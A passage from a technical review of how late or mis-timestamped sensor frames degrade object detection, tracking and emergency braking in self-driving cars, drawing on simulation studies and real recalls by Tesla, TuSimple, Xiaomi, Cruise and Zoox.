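No experiment has yet compared early and late fusion with everything else held constant. Finkenzeller and colleagues tested only one detector of each design, so their results could reflect other differences between the detectors. A simpler explanation fits the results better than the choice of design does. A detector can handle a late sensor if it can get an object's position from another source and does not require the two sensors to agree.

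### Scores that rise with delay

A longer delay sometimes gave a better score. On the highway, EPNet's recall fell from 94% to 55% when the camera was 400 milliseconds late, then rose to 62% at 800 milliseconds and 79% at 1,600.

Finkenzeller and colleagues explain that another car had reached the same spot. The old image shows the first car there and the current scan shows the second, so the data from both sensors place a car at that spot. The detector processes each pair of frames separately and cannot distinguish the two cars, and the scoring does not check whether they are the same car.

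The same can happen with a late scan. The detector draws a box around the first car in its old position, and the test matches that box with the second car, which is there now. At the highway speeds in this test, the test car and the oncoming traffic get about 89 metres closer in 1,600 milliseconds. If two oncoming cars are 89 metres apart, the second will be as far from the test car as the first was 1,600 milliseconds earlier. If they are 100 metres apart, the first car's old box will not overlap the second car's current one, and the detection will fail.

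A good score at a long delay can therefore result from how the traffic happens to be spaced, so it does not show that the detector has adapted to the delay.

### The test car's own motion

These results depend heavily on whether the researchers corrected the old frames for the test car's movement. Judging by the numbers, neither Finkenzeller and colleagues nor Shahriar and colleagues seem to have done so.

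In the left turn, all the other cars were parked, so a corrected scan would have left them in the right place. Without that correction, a LiDAR delay of 200 milliseconds reduced EPNet's recall from 96% to 2%. At 30 km/h, the test car moves 1.7 metres in that time, more than the 1.5 metres at which the overlap for a typical car falls to 50%. The turn also makes the parked cars appear to shift sideways. If the test car turns by 10 degrees per second, a car 20 metres away appears to shift by 0.7 metres, and 0.6 metres is enough to make the detection fail.

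MVXNet's results for pedestrians support the same conclusion. Its pedestrian score fell by 61%, even though a pedestrian walks too short a distance in one KITTI frame to make a detection fail. The test car's own movement is the more likely cause.

The experiments therefore best represent late frames marked as fresh, because software that uses a false timestamp cannot calculate how much movement to correct for. With a correct timestamp, the software could make that correction, and the remaining losses should come mostly from moving objects. Wang and colleagues tested their method against detectors that already make this correction.

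### True boxes and frame lengths

The result also depends on which ground-truth boxes the test uses. A test can compare detections from an old scan with where objects were when the LiDAR captured it, which shows whether the detector can still interpret the data, or with where they are now, which shows whether its output is safe to use for driving. Most of these experiments used current positions, so they counted a detection as an error even if it correctly matched where the object had been at capture.

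When all the sensors are 200 milliseconds late, Kuhse and colleagues' method gets an F1 score of 100% if only the alignment between the sensors counts, but 78% if the result must describe the intended moment.

The length of a "one-frame" delay also differs between datasets. In KITTI it is 100 milliseconds, but 200 in the version that Finkenzeller and colleagues used. The nuScenes LiDAR completes a scan every 50 milliseconds, but annotators labelled objects only every 500. Shahriar and colleagues do not specify which interval they mean by a frame.

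BEVFusion's car score fell by about two thirds, which makes a delay of 500 milliseconds much more likely than 50. In 50 milliseconds, two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, come 1.4 metres closer. An error of that size fails two of the four nuScenes distance limits, which would roughly halve the score, and most objects in a city have a lower relative speed, so their errors would be smaller. In 500 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 6.9 metres, enough to fail even the loosest limit of 4 metres.

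If this is correct, BEVFusion's one-frame delay was five times as long as MVXNet's, and its five-frame delay was 2.5 seconds. BEVFusion's smaller loss would be more impressive than it looks, although the nuScenes distance limits are also more lenient than KITTI's overlap rule. Shahriar and colleagues caution that real driving systems usually run at higher frame rates than these datasets, so a single late frame would be less out of date.

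The experiment by Finkenzeller and colleagues has other limits. Its shortest delay was 200 milliseconds, so the results don't establish where between zero and 200 milliseconds the detectors begin to fail. The highway drive contained only about 30 frames, or six seconds. The true boxes came from KITTI's training set, and the detectors had been trained on KITTI, so they may already have seen some of the test frames. That would raise their scores on undelayed frames and make the losses from delay look larger.

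The published formula also adds the delay to the frame number, which selects a later frame instead of an earlier one. If the software did the same, the "late" sensor was ahead of the other. This would have little effect on recall, because a box one metre too close overlaps the true box as much as a box one metre too far away. But the frames would have shown cars in places they had not yet reached, whereas late frames show cars in places they have already left.

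## From wrong tracks to wrong braking

A car needs an object's position and speed to decide whether to brake. A single detection gives only the position, so the tracker calculates speed by linking detections from successive frames. A stale frame puts the object in an old position, which can make the calculated speed wrong.

### How a tracker follows an object

Gu and colleagues describe the usual tracking cycle. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every object it is following should be by now, often by assuming the object has kept its last speed. It matches the new boxes to these predictions and corrects the position and speed of each matched object. It then starts a new track for every box left over and drops tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

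Trackers differ in how they match boxes. *Pylot* (2021), which presents an open-source research system for self-driving, compares several. SORT is fast and matches boxes by position, but it loses accuracy when objects are hidden or the camera moves. DeepSORT also compares the objects' appearance, which helps in those cases but takes longer.

A tracker usually confirms an object only after detecting it in a set number of consecutive frames, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *SlowTrack*. It then keeps the track for a set number of frames without a match, in case something has briefly hidden the object. *aUToTrack* (2019), a system built for a student driving competition, deletes an unconfirmed track after one missed frame but keeps a confirmed one until it has missed five in a row, which takes half a second at ten frames a second.

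These rules filter out many detection errors. Gu and colleagues cite research in which an attack on the detector may have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output. A single stale frame in a long run of good ones may therefore have no effect on driving.

### False speeds

Suppose a car 40 metres ahead is closing at 20 metres per second, and frames arrive every 100 milliseconds. The third frame is marked as fresh but is 200 milliseconds old, so it shows the car at 40 metres again.

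| Time | Actual distance | Distance in the frame | Closing speed from the last two frames | Closing speed after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40 m | 40 m | – | 20 m/s |
| 100 ms | 38 m | 38 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 200 ms | 36 m | 40 m (stale) | −20 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 300 ms | 34 m | 34 m | 60 m/s | 17.6 m/s |

If speed is estimated from only the last two frames, the car first appears to move away at 20 metres per second and then to approach at 60. At 60 metres per second, a car 34 metres away would be 0.57 seconds from collision, but the true time to collision is 1.7 seconds. The emergency brake simulated in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* acts when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, so the false speed would trigger it. Tesla recalled cars in 2021 because false object velocities could trigger their emergency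 brakes.

Most trackers smooth their measurements, commonly with a Kalman filter. It moves the estimate only part of the way from the predicted position to the measured one and corrects the speed by a similar rule:

new speed = old speed + *b* × (measured position − predicted position) / *T*

Here *T* is the time between frames and *b* is a weight that the filter calculates from the expected errors. The last column of the table assumes that *b* is 0.2 and that the position estimate moves halfway to each measurement. The tracker predicts that the car will be at 36 metres, receives a measurement of 40, and lowers its estimate of the closing speed from 20 to 12 metres per second.

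Smoothing prevents the false alarm in this example but makes the tracker overestimate the time to collision. After the fourth frame, the tracker estimates that the car is 35.4 metres away and closing at 17.6 metres per second. That gives 2.0 seconds to a collision instead of 1.7, even though the latest frame is current.

The size of the false speed depends on how much the age of the data changes from one frame to the next. For an object closing at a steady speed *v*:

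apparent closing speed = *v* × (1 − change in age / *T*)

In the example, the age first rises by 200 milliseconds and then falls by 200, which gives apparent closing speeds of −20 and 60 metres per second. If every frame is 200 milliseconds old, the age doesn't change and the speed is correct, but the position is still wrong by 4 metres. If the stream freezes and the software keeps receiving the same frame as if it were new, the age grows by *T* each time. The apparent closing speed is zero, so an approaching car seems to stay at the same distance.

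With a correct timestamp, the tracker can assign the 40-metre measurement to the moment when the car was 40 metres away. It can then calculate the speed from the second and fourth frames, which show a movement of 4 metres in 200 milliseconds, or 20 metres per second.

A false speed estimate can lead prediction to place an object in the car's path. Zhang and colleagues note that tracking can turn errors in some frames into a continuous false track. Prediction can then turn that track, at medium distance, into an apparent conflict close to the car, which makes the car brake hard. They studied attacks on sensors, but a stale frame can start the same sequence. In the earlier example of a bend, a frame 0.2 seconds old shifted a parked car 30 metres away by 2.1 metres towards the inside. If only one frame is stale, the parked car seems to jump sideways at 21 metres per second, which the smoothing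 described above reduces to about 4 metres per second. A car parked on the outside of the bend then appears to be pulling out, and within half a second its predicted path extends another 2 metres into the lane.

Sometimes the tracker cannot match the stale box at all. In the table, the third frame shows the car 4 metres from its predicted position. If the car is 4.5 metres long, the two boxes share only 6% of their combined area. A tracker that requires more overlap leaves the old track unmatched and starts a second one, so it treats one car as two.

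The tracker can also match the box to the wrong car. If two cars drive 10 metres apart at 20 metres per second, a frame half a second old shows the first car where the second one is now. The tracker may then give the first car's identity to the second.

### What tracking scores show

The standard measure, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), combines missed objects, false boxes and identity switches, which occur when the tracker assigns a known object a different identity:

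MOTA = 1 − (misses + false boxes + identity switches) / true objects

MOTA uses totals over the whole recording. With 1,000 true boxes, 100 misses, 50 false boxes and 10 identity switches, it is 84%.

Shahriar and colleagues measured how delay affects MMF-JDT, a network that jointly detects and tracks objects using camera and LiDAR data. They tested it on cars in the KITTI dataset, where frames are 100 milliseconds apart.

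| Delay | Fall in MOTA |
|---|---|
| Camera three frames late | 73% |
| Both sensors late by the same five frames | 1.4% |
| Both sensors late by random amounts, up to five frames | 60.5% |

If these are relative losses, like the detection losses in the same study, a tracker that started at 84% would drop to about 23% when the camera data arrives late.

LiDAR delay caused most of the loss in the detection tests, but camera delay mattered more for tracking. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking needs less exact positions than three-dimensional detection and that image texture makes it easier to recognise the same car again. Identity switches did rise sharply as the camera delay grew. But MOTA also counts missed and false boxes in every frame, so the 73% loss may include many detection errors. The result also comes from a single tracker. A tracker that matches boxes only by position,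 as SORT does, would not depend on images for matching.

The self-driving car can be unsafe even when the loss is only 1.4%. When both sensors are late by the same constant amount, their frames still match and stay in order with equal spacing, so the tracker can link cars correctly across frames and estimate their speeds well. But the cars' positions are half a second old, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 7.5 metres in that time.

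Boxes that far out of place would normally lower the score by much more than 1.4% if the test compared them with the cars' current positions. The test therefore probably used the cars' positions when the sensors captured the data. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that test methods may assign a system's results to the time the raw data was captured. This removes the effect of the delay from the score.

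*Pylot* uses a stricter measure, "timely accuracy", which compares each result with the road when the result becomes available. In a simulated city drive at 20 metres per second, a 35-millisecond delay halved the average precision of an otherwise perfect pedestrian detector. With a 20-millisecond delay, the detector's median score was 1.0 at 10 metres per second and zero at 40. These scores came from boxes in the camera image, so they don't translate directly into distances on the road.

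Random delays do harm under either kind of scoring because the age of the data changes from frame to frame. If the age can change by up to five frames at a time, then by the formula above, the apparent closing speed can range from −4 to 6 times the true speed. Frames may also reach the tracker in the wrong order, and the camera and LiDAR frames no longer match.

### A collision and a phantom in Autoware

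Shahriar and colleagues also tested how late LiDAR data affects a complete driving system. They connected Autoware to AWSIM Labs, a simulator made for it, and drove on a digital map of Tokyo's Nishishinjuku district. The simulated car had three LiDARs running at ten scans a second, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a camera for traffic lights. During the test, old scans marked as current repeatedly replaced fresh ones from all three LiDARs.

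In one scenario, the car entered a junction and collided head-on with an oncoming truck it had not perceived, although nearby objects were within sensor range. In another, it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed. Both errors result from the time shift described earlier.

The old scans could also make the tracker treat the current and delayed versions of one vehicle as separate objects. Autoware locates the car by comparing each LiDAR scan with a map. At 20 metres per second, a scan 0.2 seconds old places the car 4 metres behind its true position. In the simulation, such errors made the car drift out of its lane and hit kerbs and roadside objects.

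The simulation shows that late data alone can cause a collision in a complete driving system, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. The setup was also severe, because the only camera was used for traffic lights and all three LiDARs delivered old data. A car that detects obstacles with current camera images or radar might have noticed the truck.

Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle. They point out that sensor noise, brake and steering delays, and integrating real components could change the result.

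### Crash rates in other simulations

Other researchers have slowed the perception software or delayed its commands instead of supplying old scans. The planner still acts on old information, so these tests help show how much delay a car can tolerate. But they don't reproduce the mismatch between sensors that occurs when only one is late.

In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car with slowed perception crashed in all 40 runs in which it drove behind another vehicle. In one example, the car was still responding to an earlier state of the road after it had crashed.

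The table compares three studies with results for different delays. Wang and colleagues delayed the commands of SWIFT, the two-model system described earlier, on 220 simulated routes with three runs each. Weng and Yun's *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* tested networks that drive using a single camera. In *SlowPerception* (2024), the car had to avoid a vehicle ahead or stop at a stop sign.

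| Driving system | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | None added | Completed 56% of runs |
| SWIFT | 100 ms | Completed 52% |
| SWIFT | 500 ms | Completed 17% |
| SWIFT | 1,000 ms | Completed 1% |
| Single-camera networks | Up to 100 ms | Collided in 0 to 25% of runs |
| Single-camera networks | 200 ms | Collided in 83 to 100% |
| System in *SlowPerception* | About 300 ms | No failures |
| System in *SlowPerception* | Seconds, 2.5 s on average | Failed in 97% |

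Delays of one second or more were disastrous in every test that included them. The results for delays of a few hundred milliseconds disagree, partly because of how the single-camera test was designed. In that test, the time between commands increased with the delay. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, the car received only five commands a second and kept applying each one until the next took effect. By the earlier formula for worst-case age, the image behind a command could be 400 milliseconds old before a new command replaced it.

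Many of those collisions also did not involve other traffic. Each network drove 12 runs at each delay, four of them on roads without other vehicles or pedestrians. If at least ten of the 12 runs ended in a collision, the car must have hit something fixed in at least two of those four. The likely cause is unstable steering, because the network corrected for a lane position the car had already left. The sharp rise in collisions at 150 milliseconds is therefore better evidence of unstable steering than of missed obstacles.

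Ma and colleagues tested slowed perception in Apollo. The car never crashed in normal runs, but it crashed in about 95% of runs when an attack slowed its perception (their introduction gives 70%). The attack made perception 28 times slower on average, causing much longer delays than the one-frame delays in the Zoox log.

Rare delays can make driving less safe even without an attack. *COLA* (2023) shortened the longest delays in Apollo and Autoware and tested both systems in 8,000 simulated scenes of normal traffic. Safe-distance violations fell by 73% with Apollo and 47% with Autoware. Most such violations don't end in a crash, so the effect on collisions could be smaller.

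The type of manoeuvre also matters. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which driving software ran on a real vehicle computer connected to a simulator. The software received ten camera frames a second and dropped any that arrived too late to use.

| Share of frames dropped | Overtaking | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
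| 5% | 73.8% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 54.6% | 94.2% | 88.8% |

The figures are the share of successful runs. The success rate for following changes little because the distance to the vehicle ahead is fairly steady. Overtaking depends on the current positions of several vehicles, and a gap in the data can come just as the car is changing lanes. These results also show that discarding late frames can reduce the success rate, although the tests did not compare this with the effect of using them.

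A faster car has less time to recover from a delay. In a *Pylot* simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck 20 metres ahead of the car. The car had perfect perception, and only the planning software varied. Three of the six versions avoided a collision at 16 metres per second, and the versions that ran faster did better overall. The slowest version finished planning within 760 milliseconds in 99% of cases. In 760 milliseconds, the car covers about 12 of the 20 metres at 16 metres per second and almost 17 at 22 metres per second.

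### Confirming an obstacle before braking

A car that brakes for every new detection will often brake for nothing. Developers therefore require an obstacle to appear in several frames first, but this also delays braking for real obstacles. If the tracker needs *H* frames, *T* seconds apart, and the data are τ seconds old, the time from the obstacle's first appearance in a frame to its confirmation is:

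confirmation time = τ + (*H* − 1) × *T*

Confirmation over three frames at 100-millisecond intervals takes 200 milliseconds. If the data are also 240 milliseconds old, the total delay is 440 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 6.6 metres in that time.

A delay slows the car's reaction more when it also reduces the frame rate. Hsiao and colleagues assume that the software needs five frames to confirm an object. In their model, every extra 100 milliseconds of processing per frame adds 500 milliseconds to the confirmation, so the car reacts 600 milliseconds later in total. At 40 mph, the car travels almost 11 metres in that time. A transmission delay that leaves the frame rate unchanged adds only its own length to the reaction time.

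*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* shows why developers accept this drawback. Inserting a phantom obstacle on a simulated highway caused emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In almost three quarters of those runs, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a rule that ignored obstacles until they had lasted 0.3 seconds would have cut false braking to about 11% of all runs. But at 30 metres per second, a car following that rule travels 9 metres before it responds to a real obstacle.

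*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency-braking system that requires evidence from consecutive LiDAR scans before it brakes. In simulated crossings, the system braked falsely in only 1.1% of the cases that needed no braking, but it failed to brake in 24% of the avoidable collisions. When the danger was a braking vehicle ahead, which usually stays in view for longer, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The system is intended as a backup to the main driving system, which is expected to handle crossing vehicles that remain visible for several scans.

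*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a much more sensitive rule on recorded simulation runs. The rule would have triggered braking at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs without incident. Its developers then looked for less sensitive settings.

Confirmation works poorly against phantoms caused by late data. The tracker has usually confirmed a vehicle before it leaves the car's path. When late frames keep showing the vehicle in the path, they extend its existing track, so the braking system has no new object to confirm. The confirmation rule still delays the response to vehicles that have just arrived, which makes missed obstacles worse.

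The rules for dropping a track can prolong the phantom. The *Checklist* notes that a tracker can produce false detections when it is slow to remove an object that has disappeared. With *aUToTrack*'s limit of five missed frames, a vehicle could stay on the list for half a second after it disappears from the late data. This matters most for slow or stationary vehicles, because a tracker that predicts motion will move a fast one out of the path anyway. Some trackers, including the kind Ma and colleagues describe, keep unmatched tracks in memory but leave them out of their output.

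If the software knows how old its data are, it can allow for what may have happened since. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) does this for a simulated car approaching pedestrians. It assumes that a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction every half second, so after a delay of 1.5 seconds the pedestrian could be up to three metres closer than the data show. The car therefore brakes earlier when the delay is longer. This guarantees safety within the simulation's assumptions, but the car also brakes for pedestrians who never step into the road. If a late frame were marked as fresh, the car would brake as late as it would with current data.

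## Evidence from vehicles on the road

The collisions described so far happened in simulators. On public roads, companies have acknowledged timing faults in connection with a 2021 Tesla recall, a 2022 TuSimple truck crash and a 2025 Xiaomi recall, but none of the public accounts reports a stale sensor frame. There have also been reports of needless braking by vehicles from Tesla and two robotaxi companies, but the published explanations are incomplete or point to other causes.

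### Tesla's recall of October 2021

On Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving system. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

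1. While parked, a car could enter a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips slept.
2. When the car woke up, the new software could break the communication between the chips.
3. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less regularly than they should.
4. If other vehicles were nearby, the networks could report negative velocities for them.
5. The negative velocities could set off false warnings and emergency braking.

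Within hours, Tesla stopped the update from reaching more cars. On cars that already had it, Tesla switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a recall. Its first filing, on 29 October, covered 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the fix. The final count was 11,728, and all of them had the fix by 12 November.

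Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 recalled cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. All the recalled cars had the faulty software, but the fault appeared only after a certain sequence of events.

The recall report does not explain how irregular running produced a negative velocity, but the software may have misjudged the time between two results. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 30 metres per second follows a car travelling at 25, so the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second. Results normally arrive every 100 milliseconds, but the network stalls and the next one takes 700, during which the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres. If the software divides that distance by 100 milliseconds, it calculates a closing speed of 35 metres per second, and the car ahead seems to be reversing towards the Tesla at 5 metres per second. Dividing by 700 milliseconds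 gives the correct closing speed of 5 metres per second.

A stale frame marked as fresh can also reverse an object's apparent speed, as in the earlier tracking example. Alternatively, the networks may have estimated speed by comparing several images and misread them because they were unevenly spaced in time, in which case the newest image could have been current. The recall is good evidence that irregular timing can trigger emergency braking in customers' cars, but Tesla did not publish enough to tell whether old images contributed.

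### The inquiry into 695,000 Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The cars braked while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was controlling their speed. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), the regulator received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates.

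A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, more than half the 6 metres per second squared assumed for hard braking in the earlier stopping-distance examples. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The recall concerned Tesla's emergency braking, which works whether or not cruise control is on and sounds a warning when it activates. NHTSA describes the braking in these complaints as separate from that function.

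NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 and announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It judged the demonstrated hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Reports had also become rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

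The summary does not identify a cause, but some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and many drivers described shadows on sunny roads. If a car's detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car can brake for it even when every image is current.

Late frames also explain the drivers' accounts poorly. A late frame shows an obstacle where one recently was, so the driver would usually have seen a vehicle leave the lane shortly before the car braked. But the drivers reported no vehicle ahead that could have caused the braking. Delay may still have contributed to some incidents, but NHTSA published no timing data that could confirm it or rule it out.

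### A truck that followed an old command

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving truck from the developer TuSimple swerved left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. It crossed a lane of traffic and hit a concrete barrier while the safety driver tried to steer back. Nobody was hurt.

TuSimple's report to NHTSA, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, states that the driver and a test engineer had tried to engage the driving system before its computer was ready. According to an internal company report seen by *The Wall Street Journal* (the AI Incident Database reproduces part of the article), the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased. At 25 metres per second, a truck travels 3.75 kilometres in that time.

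TuSimple blamed human error, but specialists in self-driving systems told the newspaper the crash pointed to fundamental problems with the technology. The federal truck-safety agency closed its investigation without a penalty, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, and TuSimple said NHTSA had declined to open one.

The crash shows that a vehicle on a public road can act on information that is minutes old if nothing in the software checks its age. The outdated information was a command, however, so the crash is not evidence about stale camera or LiDAR frames. Fresh sensor data would not have prevented the swerve if the truck was only executing a stored command.

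### Xiaomi's parking recall

In January 2025, the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi recalled 30,931 SU7 electric cars. A software flaw could cause "timing synchronization errors" that made the parking assistant worse at detecting stationary obstacles (Monika, *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update*). Xiaomi had received 255 complaints, with the first incidents in November 2024 (McDee, 2025, *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch*).

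Of these cases, this comes closest to a missed obstacle caused by late data, because the recall links a timing fault directly to poorer detection. A timing error can misplace even a stationary obstacle if the software matches a measurement to the wrong moment in the car's movement. At 5 km/h, an error of 300 milliseconds would shift a pillar's calculated position by 42 centimetres, which matters in a tight parking space.

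The published accounts do not state which parts of the system were out of sync or by how much. McDee reports that Xiaomi traced the problem to an occasional malfunction in a cloud service that supports the parking assistant, but does not explain how the service affected timing in the car. Xiaomi first reduced the risk through the cloud service, then fixed the cars with a remote software update.

### Hard braking by robotaxis

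Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled all 1,194 of its US vehicles in August 2024 because they could brake unexpectedly. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency had examined 7,632 hard-braking events. This total includes necessary stops because the events were identified from company data using measures such as deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was justified. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist.

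Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three circumstances in which its vehicles could brake unexpectedly. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the software could react to a false risk ahead. Late data could cause a wrong prediction or a false risk, but so could many other faults. Cruise entered "NR" (not reported) in the form's field for the cause. The company told NHTSA that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

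Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 after two of them braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Both motorcyclists were injured (Claims Journal, 2025). The vehicles could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, according to *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025). Zoox changed its software, and NHTSA closed its investigation after examining data on the result (Varghese, 2025). Camera and LiDAR frames sometimes arrived out of sync in the Zoox driving log described earlier, but none of these accounts connects that problem with the braking.

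Smoke is a more obvious explanation for another Zoox recall, since it can hide a hazard from sensors even when their data are up to date. In June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that heavy smoke had hidden, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) adds that no cones had closed off the scene.

The table sorts the cases by the strength of the public evidence that timing played a role. "Possible" means only that the public record does not rule out late data.

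| Case | Fault in the public record | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, 2021 | Video networks ran irregularly | Documented |
| TuSimple crash, 2022 | Truck followed a command 2.5 minutes old | Documented, but for a command |
| Xiaomi recall, 2025 | Timing synchronization errors | Documented |
| Cruise recall, 2024 | Wrong predictions, imprecise sensing, false risks | Possible |
| Zoox recall, 2025 | Hard braking near motorcyclists and cyclists | Possible |
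| Tesla inquiry, 2022–2026 | No cause named, but shadows and the loss of radar noted | Possible, but another cause fits better |
| Zoox recall, 2026 | Smoke hid a fire scene | Other cause |

### Why the cause is hard to establish

A late frame can lead to a wrong position, then a false speed, a bad prediction and finally needless braking. An investigator who stops at any of these steps will record a perception or prediction error and miss the delay that caused it. Tesla's engineers traced the false velocities to a break in communication between two chips. Without that finding, the recall would have looked like an ordinary perception fault. Cruise publicly cited wrong predictions, imprecise sensing and false risks, but no earlier cause.

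Tesla's engineers could also reproduce the fault on the day they heard of it, but a delay that occurs only with an unusual mix of dense traffic and high processor load may never recur in a workshop.

Most near misses don't reach the public record. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so phantom braking that harms nobody can go unreported. Passengers notice phantom braking and may complain, but unless the car crashes, they are unlikely to notice that it reacted to a real obstacle 0.3 seconds late. Public data probably understate missed obstacles even more than phantom braking.

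Complaint counts also depend on publicity. NHTSA had 99 complaints about Tesla's braking at the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the inquiry in mid-February 2022. It noted that complaints coincided with the 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. A rise in complaints may therefore mean that more drivers knew where to report the problem, not that it had become more common.

Crash recorders provide little evidence about timing. The older US standard requires five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second, so a 200-millisecond delay can fall entirely between two readings. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but it has since postponed the change, which will phase in over four years from September 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). The higher rate will show more precisely when a car braked. However, investigators also need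 the capture time of the frame that led to the braking, and the recorders store quantities such as speed and brake use instead.

Manufacturers can log much more than this, but a late scan looks normal even in a complete log if the computer timestamped it on arrival.

### The US emergency-braking rule

US regulators test new cars for false braking, but they did not design the tests with late sensor data in mind. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations, requires cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians and limits braking when there is no danger. In two false-activation tests, the system may not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

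Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking. In one, the car drives over a 2.5-centimetre-thick steel plate, of the kind that covers roadworks, lying flat in the lane. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

A late frame is unlikely to make a car fail either test, because nothing moves out of the car's path. With data 200 milliseconds old, the plate and the dummy vehicles appear 4.4 metres too far away but not shifted to the side. The car must drive almost straight, turning by no more than one degree per second. At that rate, the same delay shifts an object 30 metres away by 10 centimetres to the side, while a car 1.9 metres wide has 1.3 metres of space on each side. A test could produce a phantom obstacle from late data only if a vehicle crossed the lane and left it just before the car arrived.

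Testers must also drive the car for at least a minute beforehand, so they could miss a fault that lasts only a few seconds after the car wakes from standby. Tesla's recall report does not say how long the fault in its cars lasted.

The collision-avoidance tests limit delay indirectly. In one of the most demanding, a child-sized dummy walks out from behind two parked vehicles at 5 km/h as the car approaches at up to 50 km/h. With the parked vehicles as close to the car's path as the rule allows, the dummy comes into view about 2.3 metres from the middle of that path and reaches the middle 1.7 seconds later. At 50 km/h, the car therefore has 23 metres to stop. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 12 metres, which leaves about 0.8 seconds for detection, confirmation and the build-up of brake force. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay would use a quarter of that time. But the test takes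 place on a nearly empty track, so it would not reveal delays that appear only when dense traffic slows the detector.

The automatic emergency braking rule currently applies to cars built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. The press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a proposed rule and invites public comment, although its headline makes the extension sound final. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, also reports it as a proposal. NHTSA argues that the technology has improved more slowly than expected and that 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement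 on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

As part of the proposal, NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, so manufacturers could report how often timing is the cause. The existing rule requires the braking system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions and warn the driver when it finds one. The rule mentions blocked sensors but not late data. The proposal would add procedures for checking that this monitoring works, although the press release does not specify which malfunctions testers would create.

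## Correcting late frames with known motion

A driving system can remove much of a late frame's error by calculation, without retraining its detectors, but only if the frame's timestamp is correct. For the late scan in the earlier timeline, with the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the software should shift parked cars and walls by 5.2 metres. If the scan were timestamped on arrival, the software would shift them by only 0.6 metres.

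### Ego-motion correction

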